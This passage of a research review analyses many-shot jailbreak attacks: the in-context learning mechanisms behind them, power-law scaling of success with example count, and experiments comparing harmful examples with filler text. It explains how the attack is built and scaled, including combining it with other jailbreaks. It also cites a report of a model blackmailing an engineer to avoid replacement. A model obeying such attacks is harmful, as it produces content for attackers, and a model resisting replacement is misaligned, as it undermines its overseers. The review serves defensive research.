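Switching off attention heads provides evidence that these circuits drive in-context learning. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, reads a random walk over 16 words arranged in a hidden 4 × 4 grid. Each word in the walk is a neighbour of the one before, and the model has to predict a valid next word. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads makes it much less accurate, while switching off 32 random heads barely reduces its accuracy. Without those induction heads, the model still improves as the walk gets longer, but it stops improving when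 the strongest previous-token heads are switched off.

Copying suits this task unusually well because any word that followed the current one earlier in the prompt is a valid answer. But no head can copy "fromage" from the French vocabulary prompt, because the word doesn't appear there. Some other component has to represent the task itself, and researchers have found attention heads that seem to do this by building a "function vector", a compact signal for a task such as translating into French.

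*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found these function-vector heads, not induction heads, to be the main drivers of in-context learning. They also found that function-vector heads develop out of induction heads during training. An experiment that disables one type may therefore partly disable the other.

The difference matters for many-shot attacks because the prompt usually doesn't contain the answer to the final request. Literal copying could reproduce how the invented assistant begins its replies, and a compliant opening may make the model more likely to keep complying, but the content of the answer has to come from elsewhere in the model.

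### Runaway repetition

Models sometimes repeat a word or phrase until something stops them, as the GPT-3.5 versions behind ChatGPT did with "tails". Induction heads are an obvious possible cause. Each repetition adds another earlier occurrence for them to match, so the model's own output could make further repetition more likely.

Any predictor that learns from its own output can get stuck like this, however. Suppose a model has repeated a phrase k times without a break and gives another repetition a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2), the same rule as for a coin of unknown bias. The chance that the loop lasts for at least m more repetitions is

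(k + 1) / (k + m + 1)

After one repetition, the chance of ten more is 1 in 6. After 20 repetitions, it is 21 in 31, or about 68%. A low temperature makes the model even less likely to stop repeating.

A loop alone is weak evidence that copying heads are causing the repetition. A better test is to stop the model mid-loop, switch off its induction heads and check whether the probability of another repetition falls, then do the same with an equal number of random heads. Paraphrasing the earlier repetitions would also show whether the loop depends on the exact tokens.

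### Copying random tokens

Niu and colleagues tested how general copying is in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They built prompts from random tokens, so the sequences could not have appeared in the training text. In the simplest task, a sequence of random tokens ends in a target token, some unrelated tokens follow, and then the sequence repeats up to the target, which the model has to supply.

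With ten-token sequences, the 14-million-parameter model was right 3% of the time and the 160-million-parameter model 52%. The models with 410 million parameters or more were right at least 98% of the time. This rules out the idea that models only reproduce sequences they have memorised. But performance was much less even on other tasks with random tokens:

| Task | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
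| Continue a repeated sequence | 98% | 100% |
| The same, with 5 changing tokens inserted | 65% | 84% |
| The same, with 10 changing tokens inserted | 45% | 71% |
| Pick out the first of four tokens | 62% | 78% |
| Pick out the second | 13% | 22% |
| Pick out the third | 23% | 30% |
| Pick out the last | 63% | 90% |

In the tests with inserted tokens, the insertion came before the final pair of tokens, so the last token of the prompt had appeared earlier with the target right after it. An induction head that matched only that token would still have found the answer. Accuracy fell, so the models must take more of the preceding text into account, and they seem to copy less readily when it doesn't match.

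In the last four tasks, each example in the prompt lists four tokens and then repeats the one in a particular position. The largest model did well when the repeated token was the first or last. For the middle positions, it did about as well as choosing one of the four at random. Models evidently pick up some rules much more easily than others, even when the examples support them equally well.

Niu and colleagues also found that copying was less accurate with rarer tokens. They estimated rarity from each token's number in the model's vocabulary, since common tokens usually get lower numbers. The correlation between this number and accuracy was −0.76 for the largest model. They take this as evidence against Olsson and colleagues' 2022 claim that models can complete such patterns whatever the tokens are.

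The effect of token frequency is weaker evidence against induction heads themselves. A head compares internal representations of tokens, and a model may represent rare tokens poorly because they seldom appeared in its training data. The same copying circuit would then make more mistakes with rare tokens. The models also did better on a control group of ordinary whole words than on tokens from any range of the vocabulary, which suggests that frequency isn't the only factor.

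### Learning from the examples

If a model infers a rule from the examples, its answers should depend more on them than on the wording of the instructions. De Wynter (2025) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. Eight of the nine tasks had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of zeros. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions in the main tests.

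Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people often associate with in-context learning. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started much lower but nearly caught up as the number of examples grew. Reordering the examples also made little difference.

But the models did not learn the rules reliably. Their accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples, especially with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Closely related tasks also gave very different results. Average peak accuracy was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string and 63% for checking a path through a maze. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning but relies too much on incidental features of the examples to be robust.

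To find out whether GPT-4o was following a run of labels, a tester would need its accuracy on the positive cases alone, because average accuracy isn't enough. When every example had a negative label, GPT-4o's average accuracy was at least as high as with a normal mix, which seems to count against the idea that models blindly continue a run. But a model that always answered "no" would score 50% on the balanced test sets, and GPT-4o's averages with ordinary prompts were only 43% to 58%, partly because replies in the wrong format counted as errors.

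### A run of answers in the same position

Han, Song and colleagues (2024) tested runs of answers more directly in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*. They borrowed the design from an error that infants make. An infant who has repeatedly found a toy under box A may reach for A again, even after watching someone put the toy under box B.

The researchers gave Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 models multiple-choice questions with two options. In the normal prompts, the position of the correct answer varied between examples. In the "A-not-B" prompts, the correct answer was A in every example and B in the final question. These are the accuracies on the final question after 25 examples:

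| Type of question | Llama 3 8B, normal | Llama 3 8B, A-not-B | Llama 3 70B, normal | Llama 3 70B, A-not-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 36% | 6% | 28% | 24% |
| Common sense | 92% | 62% | 92% | 90% |
| Cause and effect | 50% | 28% | 86% | 78% |
| Science | 96% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Han and colleagues report the largest effect as an 83.3% drop, which is the relative fall from 36% to 6%. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the small model did badly on arithmetic even without the run. The larger Llama model's score fell by only 8 points, which could be chance with 100 questions per condition.

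The smaller Qwen model did better on arithmetic after a run of A's. Han and colleagues suspected that it had a built-in preference between A and B, so they repeated the test with other letters. When E was correct in every example and F in the final question, the model's accuracy fell by 41%. A preference for one letter can hide the effect of a run, as can a preference for heads or tails.

Relying on the run is sometimes reasonable. If a student has seen 25 correct answers in a row in the first position, A, and cannot solve the next question, A is a sensible guess. A predictor that treated the answer key like a coin of unknown bias would put the odds of another A at 26 to 1. If the evidence from the question favoured B by 3 to 1, the combined probability of B would be 10%, and if it favoured B by 1,000 to 1, the probability would be 97%. This would explain why the small model's accuracy fell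 so far in arithmetic, where it was weak, and so little in science. As with the planted mistakes in running totals, it would still be wrong to let the run override a solution the model had worked out.

Both copying and statistical learning predict the A-not-B error. If the same words introduce every answer, an induction head can copy the "A" that followed them earlier. A model that has learned a rule such as "the first option is correct" would also choose "A". To distinguish these explanations, a tester could label the options with a different pair of letters in each question but keep the correct answer in the first position. An induction head would then have no single letter to copy, but the rule about position would still apply.

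Asking for an explanation helped only partly. After 25 examples, Llama 3 8B answered 18% of the arithmetic questions correctly when it explained its answer and 6% when it did not. Han and colleagues also report that people rarely made the error, but they tested only four mathematics students.

### When the order of labels is the pattern

De Wynter's finding that the order of examples matters little has an important exception. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers, each labeled with one of two nonsense words. The label depended on which side of a straight line the pair fell when plotted as a point. When the examples were in random order, the model learned to classify new pairs well.

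When the labels strictly alternated, the model ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the next label in the alternation, even when that pair had appeared in the prompt with the other label. A pattern that repeated only every eight labels had little or no effect.

If the examples in de Wynter's experiment were already in random order, shuffling them could not have revealed whether the model was following their order, because it would only have replaced one random order with another. To test for this, a tester should compare the same examples in a regular order and in a random one.

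### Context as a change of weights

The third explanation compares prompting to fine-tuning, in which a developer changes a model's weights by training it on examples. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer layer's response to a prompt can be written exactly as a change in the weights of its MLP.

Let x be the token being processed and C the context before it. A(x) is the attention output without the context, A(C, x) is the output with it, and W is the first weight matrix of the MLP. The change in weights is

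ΔW = W [A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying W + ΔW by A(x) gives W A(C, x), so the changed MLP has the same output for x alone as the original MLP has for x with its context. For example, if A is a single number that is 1 without the context and 3 with it, and the weight is 2, then adding the context raises the result from 2 to 6. Changing the weight to 6 and leaving out the context also gives 6. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every token position and to more realistic transformer designs.

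The result is exact, but it holds for any prompt, including one with no examples, and even for a network with random weights, so it can't show that the model has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues also write the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, the usual training method, but acknowledge that this form follows from algebra. Any series of changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss.

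Dherin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified transformer with specially chosen weights, the steps can reduce the loss on the task in the examples. In experiments on fitting straight-line relationships, the implicit weight changes also pointed in much the same direction as real fine-tuning. Neither result covers a chatbot reading invented conversations. Because the implicit change depends on the token being processed, no single set of weights reproduces the prompt's effect exactly, whereas fine-tuning produces one set that is used for all inputs.

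Direct comparisons in language models also show differences between in-context learning and fine-tuning. Confavreux and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the same labelled number pairs either in a prompt or as fine-tuning data, and its accuracy on new pairs was similar. But after fine-tuning, the activations in the middle layers collapsed into two groups, one for each label, while they remained much more varied when the examples were in the prompt. The researchers, who tested only a few simple kinds of task, conclude that models of this size probably do not perform literal gradient descent in context.

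### From an approximation to an equivalence

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* applies the fine-tuning account to many-shot attacks. Its central formula concerns Z(x), the model's internal activations for a harmful request x. After N harmful examples, the shift in these activations is supposed to be

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x) ∇L_i, for i = 1 to N

Here L_i is the training loss on the harmful answer in example i, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's weights, and η is the size of the training step. The formula describes how one small step of fine-tuning on the examples would change the activations for the request.

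The researchers conclude that the model's state under attack is "structurally isomorphic" to that of a model fine-tuned on the same examples, but their derivation does not establish this. They define the shifted activations as the result of a training step and then approximate the effect of that step. This assumes that the prompt produces the same shift, which is what they needed to show.

The approximation also requires the step to be small enough for higher-order terms to be negligible, but a step that turns a refusal into an answer, as a successful attack does, may not be that small. The researchers do not measure the neglected terms. Dividing by N also makes the formula average over the examples instead of adding them up, so if all the examples push in a similar direction, sixteen of them should move the activations about as far as one. To predict a growing shift, η would have to grow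 with the number of examples, and nothing in the derivation makes it do so.

The observed drift is evidence that something inside the model changes. The researchers recorded the activations at the final token of a fixed harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They plotted these activations in two dimensions, on axes fitted to separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts. With one harmful example before it, the request lay in the region of harmful prompts, which the models normally refuse. With 2, 4 and 8 examples it moved steadily away, and with 16 it lay among the harmless prompts.

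The other explanations predict much the same drift. If the model infers from the examples that the assistant complies, it should represent a refusal as less and less appropriate. Function-vector heads could send a stronger signal as examples accumulate, and induction heads would have more compliant replies to copy from. A longer prompt alone might also shift the activations. The main experiment has no control with harmless examples and no comparison with the activations of a model fine-tuned on the harmful ones.

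A neat plot of a model's activations can also mislead readers about what produces its answers. In the grid task, a two-dimensional plot of Llama-3.1-8B's activations comes to resemble the hidden grid. Switching off the strongest induction heads makes the predictions much worse, but the plot still resembles the grid.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

The explanations partly overlap because they describe different things. Induction heads are components, while statistical learning describes what the model works out from its prompt, whether by Bayesian updating or a cruder method. A set of copying heads could therefore carry out a rough form of statistical learning, and the algebra of implicit fine-tuning would apply to it as well. All three agree that consistent examples can strengthen a pattern without any lasting change to the model. They differ more clearly when a tester intervenes:

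| Intervention | Literal copying | Statistical learning | Implicit fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off induction heads | Large effect | Depends on whether these heads gather the evidence | No clear prediction |
| Shuffle whole examples | Little effect unless the order is a pattern | Little effect unless the order is informative | Little effect if the steps are small |
| Swap the labels | Follows the new labels straight away | Follows them once they outweigh prior knowledge | Follows them gradually |
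| Change the answer's letter but keep its position | Weakens the pattern | Pattern can survive | Pattern can survive |

Label-swapping experiments give some evidence against pure copying. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, reports that smaller models often disregard swapped labels and rely on what the labels normally mean. Sufficiently large models can learn even from labels unrelated to the task. Yet a Pythia model with only 410 million parameters copies random sequences almost perfectly, so the ability to copy is evidently not enough to make a model adopt whatever labels its prompt contains.

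Label swaps are less useful for distinguishing statistical learning from implicit fine-tuning, because under both accounts the examples can gradually override the model's prior knowledge. A better test is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples, then compare its activations and its outputs on new inputs with those of the original model given the examples in its prompt. If the two make different mistakes, the fine-tuning account is at best an approximation for that task.

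Shuffling and swapping require only control of the prompt, so anyone can try them on a commercial model. Switching off heads requires access to the model's internals. It also needs controls, because if an attack fails after a tester disables the induction heads, the model may just have lost the ability to follow a long conversation. The tester should repeat the attack with the same number of random heads disabled instead, and check that the model without its induction heads can still learn a harmless task from examples whose answers it cannot copy.

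## Measuring how a many-shot attack grows with the number of examples

A many-shot attack gives a model a prompt filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and it usually works better the more examples it contains. In the founding study, from 2024, Anil and colleagues at Anthropic tested the attack on five models that are now old: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. The attack had only just become practical, because the longest context windows had recently grown from around 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million.

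### What the founding study found

The researchers used three kinds of task. In the first, the final request asked for something harmful, such as help with deceiving people. In the second, yes-or-no questions tested whether the assistant would claim traits such as psychopathy or narcissism. In the third, the questions were harmless, but the assistant in the examples answered them with insults. For the harmful requests, a classifier built on Claude 2.0 detected refusals, and it matched human labels in about 98% of 2,000 cases.

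These are the attack success rates for harmful requests to Claude 2.0:

| Examples | Violence or hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

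The unrounded rates are all multiples of 1/256, so each probably comes from 256 answers. An entry of 0.4% would then represent a single answer, which the classifier could easily have mislabeled.

Anil and colleagues report in summary that the attack on Claude 2.0 fails completely with 5 examples and works consistently with 256, but the results varied widely between tasks. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about 8 examples, but it still refused most requests for violent or hateful content after 205. On the psychopathy questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the harmful answer nearly every time.

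Some members of the team repeated the test with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded 31% of the time on Claude 2.0. The best attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on this model succeeded 2% of the time.

The unmodified attack requires the attacker to write the assistant's side of the earlier conversation. Developers could do this through an API (the interface that lets programs use a model), but the ChatGPT and Claude.ai apps did not let users insert invented replies, which ruled out the attack there. Anil and colleagues make this claim only about the unmodified attack, so it does not show that the apps were safe from variants.

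### Varied topics and larger models

The examples did not have to match the topic of the final request. When the request concerned deception, examples only about discrimination did not work, but a mixture of every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. For most other categories, leaving out the requested category weakened the attack, but adding more examples still made it more effective.

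One explanation is that examples on a single topic support a rule limited to that topic. An assistant that complies with many requests about discrimination may have no limits, or may just be lax about discrimination. Varied examples make the second possibility much less likely. In the same way, adding a few masculine nouns to the French vocabulary prompt would show that the list isn't limited to feminine ones.

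Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Anil and colleagues conclude that larger models learn faster in context and may therefore be more vulnerable. Results in their appendix suggest that this depends on the task. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an older family of models seemed to learn at the same rate at every size, although the larger models started from a better position.

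### The power law

To describe the growth, Anil and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a stated harmful answer, averaged over many prompts. They found that it followed a power law:

expected NLL = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, and the exponent α sets how quickly adding examples makes it more likely. The NLL approaches K as n grows without limit. For a single request, the probability of the answer cannot exceed e^(−K), so a K of 3 would keep it below 5% however long the prompt became.

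If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(NLL) = log C − α log n

This formula plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. C, called the intercept, sets the line's height, and α sets its slope. The intercept is the NLL with one example. Anil and colleagues describe it as a measure of how the model behaves with no examples, but the formula becomes infinite when n is zero.

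They also tried a "bounded" version that avoids this problem:

expected NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

This formula equals C + K with no examples and behaves like the ordinary power law once n is much larger than the constant n_c. It described short prompts better, but its extra adjustable parameter also makes a good fit easier to achieve.

### A worked example

Suppose that a harmful answer consists of a single token, and that C is 10, α is 0.25 and K is 0. These invented values give the following results:

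| Examples | NLL | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.005% |
| 16 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 81 | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| 256 | 2.5 | 8.2% |
| 356 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 4,096 | 1.25 | 29% |

To find how many examples produce a probability p, solve the law for n:

n = (C / −log p)^(1/α)

For a probability of 10%, −log p is about 2.303. Dividing 10 by this gives 4.343, and raising the result to the fourth power gives about 356 examples.

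Doubling C doubles the number in the brackets, so it multiplies n by 2⁴, or 16, and the attacker needs about 5,700 examples. Halving α instead changes the power from 4 to 8, which squares the original n and raises it to about 127,000.

Such numbers protect a model only if that many examples won't fit in its context window. The longest prompts in the tests with harmful requests had nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 for each of 205 examples. A window of a million tokens would hold around 2,900 examples of that length, enough for 356 but not for 5,700. But an attacker may be able to undo an increase in C, because Anil and colleagues found that combining the attack with another jailbreak could lower it. Halving C in the worked example would cut the requirement from 356 examples to 22.

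A lower exponent gives much more lasting protection, since 127,000 examples would take up more than 40 million tokens. But the safety training that Anil and colleagues tested mostly raised the intercept and left the exponent almost unchanged.

### Seeing the trend before the attack succeeds

The NLL can show increases in a probability too small to detect by sampling, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. In the worked example, going from one example to eight raises the probability from 0.005% to 0.26%. A tester who sampled 100 answers with each number of examples would most likely see no successes, but the NLL would fall from 10 to 5.9.

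The method also takes little compute. When a model processes a prompt with 256 dialogues, it computes the probability of each reply given the dialogues before it, so a single run measures the attack at 256 different lengths.

### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues also tested prompts with growing numbers of examples from six ordinary question-answering datasets, on subjects including logic, trivia and common sense. The NLL of the stated answers also followed power laws. The researchers take this as some evidence that the attack uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If so, a developer may find it hard to block the attack without making the model worse at learning useful tasks from its prompt.

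The result makes it less necessary to explain the attack by a special weakness in safety training. If a model learns other tasks from examples in this way, we would expect it to learn harmful compliance the same way unless something prevented it. However, the comparison isn't exact, because the harmless tests used the base model from which Anthropic developed Claude 2.0, while the attacks were on the finished model.

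A more serious problem is that unrelated mechanisms can produce power laws. In the study's own mathematical model, for example, an attention head averages a signal from each of the n examples. The random variation in that average shrinks as examples accumulate, and the expected success rate approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n. But some of the head's attention goes to a marker at the start of the text, and that share also falls roughly as 1/n, so this second mechanism produces the same curve. The basic form of the mathematical model also gives an exponent of 1 regardless of language model size, so it doesn't explain why larger language models learn faster.

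Similar curves appear even when the model learns nothing from one attempt to the next. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied an attack that submits altered versions of a request until one succeeds. The negative logarithm of the attack's success rate fell approximately as a power law in N, the number of attempts.

A mixture of easy and hard requests is enough to produce a power-law curve. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. But if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average chance that all N fail is 1/(N + 1), which is close to a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fitted power laws to results from the same attack on several commercial models, but found that Llama 3 8B did not follow one.

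The evidence for a shared mechanism would be stronger if switching off particular attention heads flattened both the harmful and harmless curves, while switching off random heads did not.

### Whether a long enough prompt always works

A year before the founding study, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that safety training cannot fully protect a model from long prompts. They proved, under certain assumptions, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out.

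Their proof treats the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = w P₋ + (1 − w) P₊

The weight w is tiny in a well-trained model. Text that is typical of P₋ raises its weight, just as a run of heads raised the odds of the "always heads" hypothesis for a coin. If each sentence adds at least β on average to the logarithm of the odds, the model eventually behaves almost entirely like P₋. The theorem guarantees that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

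(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here ε is the permitted gap from the worst behaviour that P₋ guarantees, on a scale where sentences score from −1 to +1. Suppose β is 5, w is e^(−20), or about two in a billion, and ε is 0.1. The formula gives 4.7, so five sentences suffice. Reducing w to e^(−40) makes bad behaviour hundreds of millions of times rarer but raises the requirement only to nine sentences. The guarantee disappears only if w is exactly zero.

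The assumptions are demanding. The model must update the two weights exactly as Bayes' rule requires, which real models do only approximately. Each new sentence must also stay informative however long the prompt gets, but in the experiments with planted characters, Bigelow and colleagues found that each example had less effect than the one before. Wolf and colleagues show that this condition can be relaxed to allow a gradual decline, although this changes the required prompt length. Finally, P₋ must keep behaving badly whatever the prompt.

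The proof samples the prompt from P₋, which nobody can extract from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used its output as a substitute in their experiments. A few sentences of this text were enough to change the original chat model's behaviour, which is close to the three sentences they had estimated from the theory. This gives the result practical relevance, although they tested only a couple of behaviours, one of which was a lack of agreeableness.

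The theorem also doesn't show that anyone can get anything out of a model. It concerns the next sentence, not a long and accurate set of instructions, and no prompt can bring out a behaviour to which the model gives zero probability. The theorem doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks the output. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies strengthen P₊, so the attacker has to supply more text than in a single prompt. This is consistent with the plain many-shot attack, which relies on the attacker writing the assistant's replies.

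The many-shot results agree with the theorem's prediction that more text gives the attacker more influence, but they do not confirm its predicted rate. Under the theorem's assumptions, the odds of bad behaviour grow exponentially with prompt length, much faster than in the worked example. A K above zero would still be compatible with the theorem, because P₋ may itself give any particular harmful answer a probability well below one.

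### How a fitted curve can mislead

With only a few measurements, very different laws can look the same. The law from the worked example gives almost the same NLL for up to 16 examples as a second law with C = 8, α = 0.354 and K = 2:

| Examples | NLL with K = 0 | NLL with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 256 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 4,096 | 1.25 | 2.4 |

The two laws differ by at most 0.18 over the first 16 examples, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide, so a tester who stopped there would have no good basis for choosing between them. Yet under the first law, the probability reaches 10% at 356 examples, while under the second, it reaches 10% only at about 10,500 and can never exceed 13.5%.

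This uncertainty remains even when the curve is smooth. Anil and colleagues published their curves without error bars because they considered trends across many datasets more informative than precision on one. They also reused most of the same questions and answers at different prompt lengths. This reduces random jumps between neighbouring points but makes the points dependent on each other, so an unusual set of examples can shift the whole curve. A tester can estimate this error by repeating the measurement with entirely separate sets of examples.

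Extrapolation beyond the tested lengths is riskier still. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the ordinary and bounded power laws with a logistic curve and a law derived from Bayes' rule. They fitted all four to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on both ordinary and harmful tasks. They also trained small models on synthetic data, where they could fit each law to the first 5% of the points and check its predictions for the rest. These are the average errors relative to the average probability:

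| Law | Fit to real models | Fit to synthetic tests | Prediction from first 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.168 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Bounded power law | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Logistic | 0.160 | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bayesian | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.049 |

All four laws fitted the complete synthetic curves about equally well, but the bounded power law's prediction error was more than twice that of the Bayesian law. On the real models, most of the differences were not statistically significant, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. Because laws that fit equally well can differ in how well they predict, a tester should hold back the longest prompts and check whether a law fitted to the shorter ones predicts the results on them.

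A model may also behave differently near the limit of its context window. Arora and colleagues used only the first 90% of each window because many models did worse near the end. For harmless tasks, *Context Scaling* (2026) describes a law where the benefit of a longer prompt levels off and a penalty applies once the prompt exceeds the window. Some of the growth in a many-shot attack may come from length alone, since filler text can weaken refusals too.

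The mix of requests can also change the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that results from the repeated-attempt attack followed an apparent power law until the hardest request in the dataset dominated the average. After that, the share of requests for which the attack had not yet succeeded fell exponentially. This shift came later when the dataset contained more requests. Many-shot attacks work differently, but an average over a small set of requests could also depend on one or two of them when prompts are very long.

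### Why log-probability is not the success rate

The 10% in the worked example is the probability of one answer to one request. When the NLL is averaged over several requests, converting it back to a probability does not generally give the average probability. If the harmful answer has a probability of 90% for half the requests and 0.01% for the other half, the average NLL is 4.66, which converts to e^(−4.66), or 0.9%. The actual average probability is 45%. The converted figure is never higher than the true average, and it can be far lower because a few requests for which the harmful answer is very unlikely can dominate the average NLL.

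Converting an NLL to a probability is meaningless for long answers. Anil and colleagues added up the NLL of every token in an answer, and the totals for the harmful requests were roughly 400 to 560. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10^(−174), yet Claude 2.0 answered up to 37% of these requests after 64 examples. Almost all of the 400 comes from the many possible ways to word a long answer, so the total is a poor indicator of whether the model will comply.

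The wording of the answer also affects the measured exponent. Suppose the part of the negative log-likelihood that comes from complying follows the worked example, 10 n^(−0.25), and the exact wording adds a constant K = 400. Between 1 and 256 examples, the total falls only from 410 to 402.5. A tester who assumed that K was zero would measure an exponent of about 0.003 instead of 0.25 and might wrongly conclude that the model hardly learned from the examples. Exponents for one-word and long answers are therefore comparable only if the fit separates out the wording's contribution. Even then, the tester should report sampled success rates alongside the fitted law.

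### Measurements since 2024

Later work has reproduced the basic growth pattern on newer models, mostly small open ones. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Bigelow and colleagues also reproduced the effect, but they deliberately chose characters that models pick up quickly, so their results probably overstate how quickly models usually learn.

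An S-shaped curve also works well for predicting an attack's success rate directly. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) studied attacks with examples in text, images or both. It fitted the curve to some combinations of prompt features and predicted the success rate for others, with an average error of about three percentage points. This is a better test than a close fit to data already used, but it does not show how well the curve would predict success for much longer prompts.

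There is less evidence about commercial models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, remained vulnerable to many-shot attacks, but gives no success rates. None of these measurements covers GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models.

The success of a many-shot attack can also depend on how much the model reasons. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on mathematics problems. Each prompt included a passage that the model was told to ignore, which the attacker filled with text meant to produce a particular wrong answer, such as 42. The researchers varied both the length of the many-shot attack and the amount of computation the model spent on reasoning. Across the attacks they tried, more reasoning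 usually lowered the success rate, in many cases to near zero. Sometimes the rate rose first, perhaps because a model needs a certain amount of computation to follow the attacker's pattern at all.

These problems had one correct answer and a clear instruction about what to ignore. Zaremba and colleagues found mixed results on requests for harmful information, where the rules are more ambiguous. A curve based only on the number of examples would be incomplete for a reasoning model, because the same prompt can have a different effect when the model reasons for longer.

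The NLL is also harder to measure in such models. The probability of a final answer depends on the reasoning before it, so a tester would have to add up the answer's probability over every possible line of reasoning. In practice, the tester can only sample some of them and may again miss the rare ones that lead to a harmful answer.

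## Separating the planted pattern from the length of the prompt

Adding examples to a many-shot attack also makes the prompt longer. If the attack gets stronger, the model may be learning from the examples that the assistant complies, or safety training may work less well in long prompts, whatever they contain. To tell these explanations apart, a tester has to compare harmful examples with harmless text of the same length.

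Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and concluded that length matters most. But nearly all their results come from prompts that also contained a second attack.

### Harmful examples against filler

Kim and colleagues' main experiments used six Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt opened with an instruction, continued with examples or filler, and ended with one of 50 harmful requests. The researchers ran each condition five times, shuffling the examples, and GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful.

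The filler included harmless questions and answers, a single example repeated hundreds of times, essays by the programmer Paul Graham, and "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin-like text that designers use as a placeholder. These are the attack success rates for the two models that reacted most to the longest prompts:

| Text before the request | Llama-3.1-70B, 4,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-70B, 16,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-70B, 128,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, 128,000 tokens |
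|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 0% | 1% | 85% | 87% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 7% | 2% | 68% | 50% |
| Harmless examples | 57% | 33% | 33% | 71% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 22% | 20% | 79% | 4% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 54% | 49% | 85% | 8% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 58% | 14% | 76% | 10% |
| Essays | 86% | 79% | 15% | 68% |
| Meaningless prose | 48% | 45% | 95% | 18% |

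Without any examples or filler, the rates were about 3% for the Llama model and 10% for the Qwen model. At 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, every kind of harmless filler worked better on Llama-3.1-70B than harmful examples did. The model cannot have learned harmful compliance from essays or placeholder text, so something other than the planted pattern must explain those results.

Length alone doesn't explain them either. The prompts in the last column are all about equally long, yet success ranges from 4% to 87%. Content also mattered for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Kim and colleagues tested with its safety filters off. It gave harmful answers about 14% of the time with no examples and 31% of the time after 512 different harmful examples, but only 1% of the time after 512 copies of one harmful example and 3% after copies of a harmless one.

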